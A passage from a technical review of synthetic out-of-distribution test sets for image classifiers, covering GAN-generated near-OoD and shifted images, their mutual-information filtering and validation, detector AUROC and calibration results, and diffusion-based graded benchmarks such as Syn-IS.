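| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The entropy of the average hardly changes from row to row, but MI rises from 0 to its maximum for two networks. In the first row, both networks are unsure in the same way, as they might be about a photograph of a cat and a dog. The generator of Lee and colleagues would tend to produce such an image, because it is trained to make images that get uniform predictions, but an MI of 0 would mark the image as familiar.

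Mutual information (MI) is a term from information theory. In a Bayesian model, it measures how much we can expect to learn from the correct label about which weights are right. If the networks already agree, we learn little from the label. Mukhoti and colleagues note that researchers also use MI to choose which images to label next, because it captures uncertainty due to a lack of data.

MI measures disagreement among the networks, which often, but not always, goes with a change of class. The networks may disagree about a dog in an unusual pose because they were trained on few similar images. They may also agree about something unfamiliar, as the MNIST ensemble did about the letter I.

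### The two generator objectives

For near-OoD images, Mukhoti and colleagues train the generator to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{near} = \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] + \lambda_p \, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x, G(z))] - \lambda_s \, \mathbb{E}_z[\mathcal{L}_{MI}(G(z))].$$

The first term falls when the discriminator classifies the image as real. Training the generator also lowers LPIPS, which has a plus sign, and raises MI, which has a minus sign. The generated images therefore look more like a training image $x$, but the ensemble disagrees more on them. The positive numbers $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ weight the two added terms.

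The first and last terms conflict. An ideal discriminator would give $D = 0$ to any image that the training distribution can't produce, which is the worst result for the generator. The generated images are therefore a compromise between the two terms, and they aren't guaranteed to fall outside every training class.

Near-OoD images start from noise, so they have no paired original with which to compare them. The objective averages LPIPS over training images instead. If $x$ is a random training image, $g$ the features of the generated image and $\mu$ the average features of the training images, then

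$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) - g \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - g \rVert^2.$$

Only the last part depends on the generated image, so the LPIPS term draws the image towards the average features at each position. These averages may not match the features of any real photograph, so most of the pressure to look like a plausible photograph must come from the discriminator. If $x$ came from a chosen class, $\mu$ would be the average for that class.

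For shifted images, the generator is a Pix2Pix model, a GAN that takes an image as input and transforms it. Its objective reverses both signs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{shift} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\log(1 - D(x, G(x, z)))] - \lambda_p \, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x, G(x, z))] + \lambda_s \, \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\mathcal{L}_{MI}(G(x, z))].$$

LPIPS now has a minus sign, so the generator makes the output look different from its original, while MI has a plus sign, so the generator also keeps the ensemble in agreement. Here $x$ is the image that the generator transforms, so LPIPS compares two versions of the same picture, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed it to do.

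The discriminator in a Pix2Pix model takes pairs of images as input. Here a "real" pair is a training image and an identical copy, so the first term encourages the generator to return its input unchanged, while the LPIPS term pushes it to make changes.

Low MI doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same. If a transformation changed a truck so much that every network classified it as a ship, MI would be close to zero. The objective has no term for the original label, although that label would be available for every training image. Adding a term that penalized ensemble predictions that differ from the label would match the definition of a shifted sample more closely.

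### Networks, weights and filters

The networks used to calculate MI have different architectures to encourage varied predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues generate near-OoD images using DCGAN, a simple convolutional GAN, for MNIST and the larger BigGAN for the other datasets.

| Training data | GAN for near OoD | Networks used to calculate MI | MI range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DCGAN | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
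| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN | DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, ResNet-110, VGG-16, Wide-ResNet-28-10, Inception-v3 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | BigGAN | Same six architectures as for CIFAR-10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| ImageNet | BigGAN | ResNet-18, MobileNet-v3-Large, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

They set $\lambda_p$ to 1 and train GANs with 11 values of $\lambda_s$, from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They pool the images from all of these GANs, rather than picking the best one, and keep those whose MI falls within the range in the table. For the shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they searched over different values and chose $\lambda_p = 2$ and $\lambda_s = 1$.

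The lower limit removes images on which the ensemble agrees about as well as it does on real ones. Mukhoti and colleagues choose it to minimize the overlap in MI between generated images and real validation images. The upper limit is always 0.4 higher and is meant to remove images too unlike the training data.

With natural logarithms, the CIFAR-10 filter would keep only the worked example with an MI of 0.33. But the paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. With base 2, the values 0.15, 0.33 and 0.69 become 0.21, 0.48 and 1, so the filter would also keep the first example. To reproduce the sets, one needs to know which base was used for the limits.

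The same MI limits also aren't directly comparable across ensembles of different sizes, because MI can't exceed $\log T$. With natural logarithms, this maximum is 1.10 for the three ImageNet networks and 1.79 for the six CIFAR networks. An MI of 0.8 is therefore 73% of the maximum for ImageNet but 45% for CIFAR-100.

The filter affects how hard the test is. The ensemble disagrees most on images above the upper limit, so these would probably be the easiest for a detector based on disagreement. Removing them makes the test harder for such detectors, while removing images below the lower limit makes it easier. Mukhoti and colleagues say that a width of 0.4 gave good samples, but they don't derive it from the definition of near OoD.

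### Do the images have the intended properties?

Mukhoti and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 versions of their sets in two ways. One check, of the images' meaning, used confusion matrices, which count how often a classifier assigns images of each class to each possible label. The predictions came from a new ensemble with the same six architectures as before. The predicted classes broadly matched the original labels on shifted images, but on near-OoD images the predictions for each class were mostly wrong.

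This is useful evidence for the shifted images, because their original labels are known and MI alone could not have ensured the match. Still, a match that holds only "broadly" can have many exceptions. Elsewhere in the paper, Mukhoti and colleagues argue that their transformation should make classifiers confident but inaccurate. When a classifier mislabels a shifted truck, we can't tell from the matrix whether the classifier failed or the image no longer shows a truck.

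The near-OoD result is harder to interpret because an image generated from noise has no original to take a label from. Its label is presumably the class given to BigGAN as input. If so, the matrix shows that the ensemble doesn't classify most of the images generated as cats as cats. It could still classify them as dogs or ships, which are also training classes.

A matrix of most probable labels also doesn't show how confident the ensemble was. Many errors were to be expected, because the filter had selected images on which networks of these six designs disagree. But the new ensemble makes it less likely that the generator had merely exploited quirks in the first ensemble's weights.

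For appearance, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate image generators. One runs two sets of images through an Inception network trained on ImageNet and fits a Gaussian to the features of each set. If the Gaussians have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

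where $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give an FID of 2.

Generated near-OoD CIFAR-10 samples had a much lower FID to the CIFAR-10 training images than SVHN did, and a slightly lower one than CIFAR-100. Generated shifted CIFAR-10 samples had a higher FID than most, but not all, kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C (the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C) at their highest strength.

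These results fit the intended categories, but only for each set as a whole. A set could have a low FID even if some of its images were ordinary cats and others were meaningless. FID's features come from a network trained to recognize objects, so it doesn't measure appearance alone, and the FID of CIFAR-100 may be higher partly because CIFAR-100 shows different things. Mukhoti and colleagues call FID independent because they didn't use it in training, but LPIPS, like FID, relies on the features of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

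In a further comparison using ImageNet, they scaled the shifted images and the ImageNet-C corruptions so that the pixel values changed by the same total amount, then measured the LPIPS between each image and its original. The LPIPS was higher for their shifted images than for the corruptions. This confirms that the generator learned to maximize LPIPS, but it doesn't show whether people would find the changes larger.

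None of these checks used human judges. A simple human check would be to show people individual near-OoD images and ask whether they see any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This would give a contamination rate like the ones Bitterwolf and colleagues measured for photographs.

Mukhoti and colleagues looked at near-OoD images from ten ImageNet classes and found patches of the original classes in an odd order, which made the objects unrecognizable. They argue that an OoD image needn't show a real object as long as it looks similar to the training images and has a different meaning. This fits their definition, but a jumble of dog parts has a different meaning because it shows no whole animal, whereas a tayra is a different animal. A detector might flag the jumble because its parts are in the wrong places, but checking for misplaced parts wouldn't help it detect a tayra.

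## What do GAN-generated samples reveal about detectors?

Detectors score far lower on the near-OoD images that Mukhoti and colleagues generated from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on the conventional OoD sets for the same data. On ImageNet, the drop is smaller and has exceptions. The low scores are hard to interpret because a detector can score low either by missing unfamiliar images or by correctly accepting images that still show a familiar class.

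### Scores on the near-OoD sets

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC of softmax entropy on each generated near-OoD set.

| ID data | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.29–73.15% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.43–80.56% | 85.25–87.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.06–63.96% | 75.36–80.36% |

The same MNIST networks score about 99% on Fashion-MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 transformers score at least 98% on CIFAR-100. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, softmax entropy is barely better than guessing.

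Other detectors helped only a little. ViT-L/16 with the Mahalanobis detector achieved the best transformer result, at 89.47% for CIFAR-10 and 84.72% for CIFAR-100. Ensembles of five convolutional networks reached 81.07% to 87.07% for CIFAR-10, but only 52.42% to 64.66% for CIFAR-100.

For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues compared the generated near-OoD set with four sets of real photographs. These are the AUROCs for ViT-L/16, the strongest network they tested.

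| Detector | Generated near OoD | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.6% | 90.7% | 64.1% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| Softmax entropy | 84.7% | 92.4% | 66.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Energy | 85.3% | 93.5% | 70.4% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| MaxLogit | 86.8% | 94.2% | 72.1% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 88.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

These figures date from 2022 and 2023. There seem to be no published results on the generated sets for newer networks such as DINOv3.

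### Are they harder than every set except Species?

Mukhoti and colleagues say that, apart from Species, every conventional set is easier than their generated one for all networks and detectors. Their own ImageNet results don't quite support this. They tested four transformers with five detectors each and two convolutional networks with six, which makes 32 combinations. The claim holds for all 20 combinations with a transformer. But in five of the 12 with a convolutional network, ImageNet-O has the lower AUROC:

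| Network and detector | ImageNet-O | Generated near OoD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, softmax entropy | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, MSP | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, softmax entropy | 57.0% | 57.6% |

The gaps are about a point or less, and ImageNet-O consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50, so it was likely to be hard for these networks. These networks also do badly on everything else. For example, the MSP with ResNet-50 scores only 61.4% on Textures. This ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 80.86%, well above the standard version's 76%, which suggests a modern training recipe of the kind that lowers logit-based scores. We can therefore learn little about the generated images in particular from its low score on them.

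AUROC is lower on Species than on the generated set in all 32 combinations, but mislabelling probably accounts for much of the gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1k objects in 57% of the Species images they checked. If a detector scored those images like any other ID images, its AUROC on Species could not exceed 71.5%, however well it detected the rest. The ensemble reached 77.3%, so it must score the contaminated images as somewhat less familiar than ordinary ID images. Species is therefore weak evidence that real photographs of new classes are harder to detect than the generated images.

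The ImageNet-O score for ViT-B/32 with softmax entropy also differs between the two versions of the paper by Mukhoti and colleagues, without explanation. It is 84.94% in the 2022 preprint and 78.94% in the 2023 version. Both give 76.98% on the generated set, so the gap between the two sets shrank from eight points to two.

### Do they rank networks in the same order?

A harder test is only useful for choosing a network if it puts the better ones first. Mukhoti and colleagues report that networks and detectors that do well on their sets also do well on conventional ones. (The preprint called the order of the four transformers "exactly the same", which became "broadly consistent" in 2023.) They support this with plots but give no correlation. One can calculate it from their scores using Spearman's formula,

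$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of networks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of network $i$.

The transformers rank L/16, L/32, B/16, B/32 by softmax entropy on the generated ImageNet set and B/16, L/16, L/32, B/32 on OpenImage-O. The rank differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. The two convolutional networks come fifth and sixth on both sets. Including them leaves the sum at 6 but raises $n$ to six, so the correlation roughly doubles to $\rho = 1 - 36/210 = 0.83$ even though the transformers' rankings differ as much as before.

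The next table gives the same calculation for the other sets, with six networks for ImageNet and ten for each CIFAR dataset. The last column uses the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images instead of the score on the generated set.

| ID data, real OoD set | Generated set, all networks | Generated set, four transformers | Accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
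| ImageNet, Species | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, Textures | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, OpenImage-O | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Much of the correlation over all networks comes from the split between transformers and convolutional networks, since every transformer beats every convolutional network on every set here. If the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average 0.69 for the six ImageNet networks and 0.73 for the ten CIFAR networks. The 0.74 for SVHN is about what this split alone would produce.

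The correlations over four transformers avoid this problem but are very unstable. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a random order matches perfectly one time in 24 and reaches at least 0.8 one time in six. On generated near-OoD CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 scores 85.33% and ViT-L/32 scores 85.25%, a gap smaller than their reported variations of 0.12 and 0.20 points. Swapping the two would raise the correlation with CIFAR-100 from 0 to 0.4. So the 0 doesn't prove that the generated set misorders good networks, and the 1.00 for ImageNet-O doesn't prove that it orders them correctly.

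The comparison with accuracy seems more informative. On ImageNet, accuracy ranks the six networks in the same order as the generated set does. On CIFAR-10, accuracy predicts the results on both real sets better than the generated set does. The generated set is clearly the better predictor in only one of the eight rows, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Someone who only wants to choose a network could learn about as much from accuracy on the ordinary test set, without training a GAN.

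In fairness to Mukhoti and colleagues, real OoD sets don't always produce the same ranking either. ImageNet-O ranks the six networks exactly as the generated set does, so its correlation with OpenImage-O is also 0.83 across all six and 0.4 across the transformers alone.

### Do they rank detectors in the same order?

The evidence here is better. For each of the four transformers, the five detectors rank in the same order on the generated set as on ImageNet-O. Unsurprisingly, the ensemble is always first and the MSP last, but second place varies. On both sets, the energy score is second with both Base transformers and MaxLogit is second with both Large ones.

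The match also holds for the two convolutional networks and the other three real sets, so all 24 comparisons (six networks, four real sets) agree.

However, the detectors also rank in the same order on all four real sets, so the choice of test set never matters in this experiment. All the detectors except Mahalanobis use the classifier's outputs, and Mahalanobis, which was tested only on the convolutional networks, comes last on every set. In OpenOOD, by contrast, several detectors ranked differently on near and far sets. Testing whether a generated set can predict such a change requires detectors that do better on some real sets than on others.

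The CIFAR results include a suitable pair of detectors, softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. Ten networks, two ID datasets and two real OoD sets for each ID dataset give 40 comparisons between them. In 33 of these, the same detector does better on both the generated set and the real set. But always choosing the Mahalanobis distance, without looking at any OoD images, also picks the better detector for the real set in 33 cases.

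Some of the seven mistakes are serious. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, entropy beats the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, 80.82% to 73.42%, but the Mahalanobis distance is ahead on the generated set, 62.38% to 62.19%.

### Confident mistakes on shifted images

Shifted images keep their class, so Mukhoti and colleagues used them to test calibration instead of rejection. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points. ImageNet-A contains real photographs of known classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

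| Network | Ordinary validation images | ImageNet-A | Worst corruption in ImageNet-C | Generated shifted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.62 | 14.16 | 18.61 | 26.15 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.70 | 23.13 | 19.21 | 29.15 |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.35 | 12.67 | 13.44 | 22.76 |
| ViT-L/32 | 2.51 | 13.20 | 15.76 | 23.54 |

The errors are much larger for CIFAR-10. The six convolutional networks have an ECE of 49.64 to 56.25 points on the generated shifted set, compared with 22.87 to 34.45 on the worst corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

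These CIFAR-10 figures also put an upper bound on the networks' accuracy. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an ECE of 56.25 points means an accuracy of at most 43.75%. By the same argument, none of the six networks can classify much more than half of the shifted images correctly.

That is hard to reconcile with the check described earlier, in which an ensemble of the same six architectures "broadly" predicted the original labels. An ensemble can be more accurate than its members, and low accuracy doesn't prove that the images no longer show their original class. But if many of the shifted trucks no longer look like trucks to a person, it isn't useful to count the classifier's "errors" on them as calibration failures.

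Another objection is that the high ECE comes from the training objective, which rewards large changes that leave an ensemble in agreement. Mukhoti and colleagues expected the objective to have this effect, and take the high ECE as confirmation that the generator has learned something other than random distortion.

The set is reasonable as a stress test. The transformers were not in the ensemble that guided the generator, so the images exploit a weakness that different architectures share. But the result can't be used to predict how well calibrated a classifier will be on fog, sketches or scans from another hospital, because those changes aren't chosen to keep classifiers in agreement. The set also isn't needed to rank these four transformers by ECE, since their order is the same on the ordinary validation images.

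### Training on the generated images

Mukhoti and colleagues also used generated near-OoD CIFAR-100 samples for outlier exposure. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, each with different outliers, and tested them on Places365 and Textures, neither of which had been used as outliers.

| Outliers in training | ResNet-50, Places365 | ResNet-50, Textures | Wide ResNet, Places365 | Wide ResNet, Textures |
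|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.17% | 68.71% | 75.43% | 73.62% |
| SVHN | 72.30% | 70.07% | 76.21% | 75.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.23% | 72.17% | 78.40% | 77.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 75.69% | 74.75% | 80.34% | 80.06% |
| Generated near-OoD CIFAR-100 | 75.80% | 74.92% | 80.61% | 80.12% |
| 500 other ImageNet classes | 76.44% | 74.87% | 81.70% | 80.77% |

The generated images raise the AUROC by 4.6 to 6.5 points over ordinary training and lower accuracy by less than one point. They do about as well as Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of real photographs. This is useful in practice because anyone with a training set could make such outliers.

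This is weaker evidence that the images make a good test. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a similar experiment with driving scenes, in which pasting synthetic objects into the images improved OoD detection. Removing the poor-quality images made no clear difference, and pasting in objects cut from ordinary photographs worked about as well. The paper conjectures that training, unlike benchmarking, doesn't need very realistic images.

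The same experiment also supports using the generated set as a test, though Mukhoti and colleagues don't mention this. They tested the networks trained without generated outliers on generated near-OoD CIFAR-100. With ResNet-50, the AUROC rises from 56.38% with no outliers to 60.45% with SVHN, 62.60% with CIFAR-10, 64.11% with Tiny-ImageNet and 65.32% with the ImageNet classes. For both ResNet-50 and the Wide ResNet, these five training methods rank in the same order on Places365 and Textures as on the generated set. Accuracy could not have predicted this order, because both networks were most accurate when trained without any outliers. So at least for one way of improving a classifier, a better score on the generated images went with a better score on real ones.

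### Do the near-OoD images still show a known class?

Without a human check, nobody knows how many of the images still show a training class. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a quarter of the generated near-OoD CIFAR-10 images still look in-distribution to every detector, and the other three quarters are exactly as hard as CIFAR-100. A network with an AUROC of $A$ on CIFAR-100 would then score

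$$0.25 \times 50\% + 0.75 \times A$$

on the generated set. For ViT-B/16, $A$ is 98.33%, which gives 86.2%, and the actual score is 87.0%. For DenseNet-121 the formula gives 77.9% and the actual score is 78.8%. It comes within three points for all ten networks.

This shows that contamination could account for the whole drop on CIFAR-10, in which case detectors would have no new weakness there. It doesn't show that a quarter of the images are contaminated, because uncontaminated images that are harder than CIFAR-100's could produce similar scores.

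The explanation fails when CIFAR-100 is the training data. To account for the transformers' scores, 32% to 40% of the images would have to look in-distribution, but for the convolutional networks the figure would have to be 55% to 96%. A single contamination rate can't produce both results, so many of these images must be harder for the convolutional networks than CIFAR-10's photographs are, regardless of what the images show.

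### Do detectors respond to the generator?

Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to class, such as odd textures. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on ordinary generated images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 25 images per class from BigGAN and 25 from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They want detectors to flag synthetic images as a distinct kind of OoD. However, a detector meant to find new classes should treat these images as familiar, so its ideal AUROC is about 50%.

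Averaged over the two generators, the MSP scored 64.8% with a vision transformer and 55.6% with a ResNet-50. DICE, which keeps only the weights that contribute most to each class, reached 77.8% with the transformer. Part of any detector's success on the generated near-OoD images might therefore come from detecting traces of the generator rather than the absence of the class.

With ResNet-50, Mukhoti and colleagues report an MSP score of 53.4% on their near-OoD images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found a slightly higher score, 55.6%, on images that are supposed to show known classes. The two ResNet-50s were trained differently, so this is only a hint that the change of class may have made no difference for this network.

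The missing control is to run the same networks on both ordinary BigGAN images and the near-OoD ones. This would have taken little extra work for CIFAR-10, because Mukhoti and colleagues had already generated ordinary BigGAN images to compare their FID.

### Does selection by disagreement make the test unfair?

Mukhoti and colleagues selected the near-OoD images by mutual information, which favours images that single networks label confidently. This may handicap single networks, particularly those that share an architecture with the ensemble's members, much as ImageNet-O handicaps ResNet-50.

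The CIFAR-10 results show no sign that the generated samples are especially hard for the architectures that guided the generator. Those are the six convolutional architectures in the table, and their scores drop by only 6 to 10 points between CIFAR-100 and the generated set. The transformers, which had no part in the selection, drop by 11 to 13 points.

Ensembles also gain no unusual advantage on the generated set. Replacing a single network with an ensemble of five removes 27% to 35% of the wrongly ordered pairs there, and 28% to 35% on CIFAR-100. As a precaution, Mukhoti and colleagues tested only ensembles of five networks with the same architecture. On this evidence, selecting samples by disagreement is a smaller problem than the lack of a human check.

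### Does it matter that the images show no real object?

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the scrambled ImageNet images needn't show real objects, citing the preserved order of performance and the outlier-exposure results.

That view is right in principle, since researchers accept tests on noise and black images, which show no object either. But the defence rests largely on the order of performance. That evidence is good for detectors of similar types and for the outlier-exposure networks, but weak for choosing between architectures or very different detectors. Scrambled patches may also favour some detectors over others. A network that responds mainly to local texture could class a jumbled dog as familiar, yet still flag a real animal with unfamiliar fur.

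### Can a benchmark do without an external OoD set?

Mukhoti and colleagues infer from the preserved order that evaluating OoD detection might not require a separate OoD dataset. They acknowledge that this assumes results on conventional benchmarks indicate real-world performance. But they also criticize those benchmarks as arbitrary choices whose results aren't guaranteed to carry over to the real world. If the criticism is right, agreement with conventional sets can't validate the new ones, and if it is wrong, there is less need to replace the conventional sets.

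The four CIFAR-10 transformers spread over 1.75 points on the generated set, compared with 0.60 on CIFAR-100 and 0.13 on SVHN. However, the reported variation also grows, from about 0.01 points on SVHN and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 to 0.16 on the generated set. Relative to that variation, the generated set separates the transformers no better than SVHN does, and less well than CIFAR-100. These results therefore give little support to the argument that the old sets rank systems correctly but are saturated, so that a harder set is needed to tell the best ones apart.

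The method also depends on more than the training set, because its LPIPS term requires a pretrained network, normally one trained on ImageNet. This is a minor drawback for photographs, but such a network may measure similarity poorly between X-rays or microscope images, where OoD sets are hardest to find and the method would be most useful.

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support for the general idea in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*. They study detectors that learn only what normal images look like, such as pictures of one bird species or of undamaged products. They make artificial anomalies from as few as ten normal images, by pasting a piece of an image elsewhere in the same image or by blending two images with a diffusion model, and use these anomalies to choose among ten pre-trained networks. In seven of eight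 cases, the network they chose also performed best on real anomalies.

Fung and colleagues also found that outliers from unrelated datasets were so easy to detect that they were no help in choosing a network, which supports using images close to the training data. Their study doesn't replicate the work on GAN-generated sets, because the task, generator and detector are all different, but they did make the right kind of check by testing whether the network chosen with synthetic images was also the best on real ones. There appears to be no published replication or direct critique of the GAN-generated sets, though a less visible one may exist.

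The inference is therefore too strong for the evidence. For a new kind of image with no OoD set, a generated set is better than none, and it may well show whether a change in training has helped. It can't yet replace real images for choosing between a distance-based detector and a logit-based one, or between two good transformers.

To be more cautious, a developer could leave a GAN-generated set out of the summary scores, report it separately, and also collect a small set of real images. Bitterwolf and colleagues leave their artificial images out of the summary scores because those images don't represent a varied collection of photographs.

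## Have diffusion models produced better synthetic test images?

Many of the GAN-made near-OoD images show jumbled parts and no recognizable object. A diffusion model can draw a named object in a named style, so it should be clearer what each test image shows. So far, researchers have mostly used such images to train detectors rather than test them. The most ambitious test set, Syn-IS, offers far more control than the GAN sets, but its makers do not report how often its images match their prompts.

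### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, one mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. A network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture and a text description $c$. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

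At each step the network makes one estimate with the text and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big).$$

If the model estimates a value as 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of $s = 10$ gives 1.2. Since $c$ is ordinary text, one can change the content by replacing "a watercolour of a weasel" with "a watercolour of a tayra", or the appearance by replacing it with "a photograph of a weasel". The GAN losses could influence content and appearance only through indirect measures.

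### The argument against a sharp border

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding whether an image is OoD to the Sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but if one keeps removing grains, the heap eventually disappears, and nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how different an image must be from the training data to count as OoD. They propose measuring that difference rather than debating where the cutoff lies.

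Their examples are images whose labels make them OoD although their content is familiar. "African bush elephant" counts as a new class beside ImageNet-1k's "African elephant", and a picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is also an ImageNet-1k class. But careful inspection, like that used to build NINCO, can remove these labelling problems. The paradox better fits cases like the pickup truck, where careful people can disagree about where a class ends. Grading is also more practical for millions of images, which nobody can inspect by hand.

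### Measuring the two kinds of shift

The IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark relies on CLIP's image and text vectors. An orthogonal matrix rotates each vector without losing information. The first half of the rotated vector is meant to represent content, and the second half appearance.

They learn the matrix from text alone, since it is easy to write texts that differ in one respect only. Each training step uses three, such as "a photo of a dog" ($a$), "a photo of a boat" ($b$) and "a sketch of a dog" ($c$). In the content half, $a$ should be closer to $c$, and in the appearance half it should be closer to $b$. The losses are

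$$L_{sem} = d(a_{sem}, c_{sem}) - d(a_{sem}, b_{sem}) + m,$$
$$L_{cov} = d(a_{cov}, b_{cov}) - d(a_{cov}, c_{cov}) + m,$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $m$ a fixed margin. CLIP places texts and images in a shared space, so the same matrix can then split the vector of an image.

The semantic shift of a test image $x$ is its distance to the closest ImageNet-1k image $x'$ in the content half:

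$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_{x'} d(x_{sem}, x'_{sem}).$$

The covariate shift is the same distance measured in the appearance half. In practice, Long and colleagues measure to the tenth-closest image to reduce noise. They divide each scale into eight grades, which sorts about 11.6 million ImageNet-21k photographs into 64 groups.

To check the split, they classified ImageNet-1k images using the full CLIP vector and each half separately. Accuracy was 70.11% with the full vector, 67.49% with the content half and 7.31% with the appearance half. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the appearance half still contains some information about the class. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, the content half was slightly more accurate than the full vector (66.81% against 64.82%), as expected if it ignores style.

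Semantic and covariate shifts tend to occur together in real photographs. Of the 43,793 images in the highest covariate grade, 38,703 are also in the highest semantic grade and none is in the lowest. ImageNet-21k therefore has almost no pictures of familiar things in very unfamiliar styles, but generated images can supply them.

Long and colleagues use CLIP to measure distance, assuming that its training covered everything in the benchmark. This makes IS-OOD a doubtful test for detectors that also use CLIP, because they would measure distance in the same way.

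### Generating Syn-IS

For the generated companion set, Syn-IS, they combined ImageNet-21k labels with 51 style templates written for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The styles include watercolour, pixel art, film noir, stained glass and several kinds of papercut. They had already dropped styles that badly distort the object or tend to produce dangerous content.

They graded each prompt by the distance between its CLIP text vector and the vectors of ImageNet-1k images. SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of the model, then made 5,000 images for each of the 64 groups, or 320,000 in total. At the reported speed of about 400,000 images a day, this takes less than a day on one A100 graphics processor.

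Each image's grade therefore depends on its prompt, whatever the model generated. If the prompt specified a tayra and the model generated a weasel, the image would still count as a tayra. Long and colleagues could have graded the generated images as they graded the photographs, but they don't describe doing so. Distances between text and images also may not be on the same scale as distances between two images, so grade 3 in Syn-IS may not correspond to grade 3 in the photographs.

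They ran safety checks on the prompts and images. It is unclear whether they also removed bad images, because the documentation mentions cleaning to reduce generation errors in one place and says in another that none was done.

### Results by grade

Long and colleagues tested eight post-hoc detectors with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. Each group in turn supplied the OoD images. To summarize the results, they averaged the AUROC at each grade and fitted a straight line. If $x_i$ is the average at grade $i$, the slope over eight grades is

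$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} (x_i - \bar x)(i - 4.5)}{42}.$$

They report the size of the change in AUROC as "sensitivity" and its direction through a separate correlation. The table combines the two, so each value is the average change in AUROC, in points, for each additional grade of shift. RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features.

| Detector | Semantic, photographs | Semantic, Syn-IS | Covariate, photographs | Covariate, Syn-IS |
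|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | +2.33 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | +2.71 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | +2.71 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
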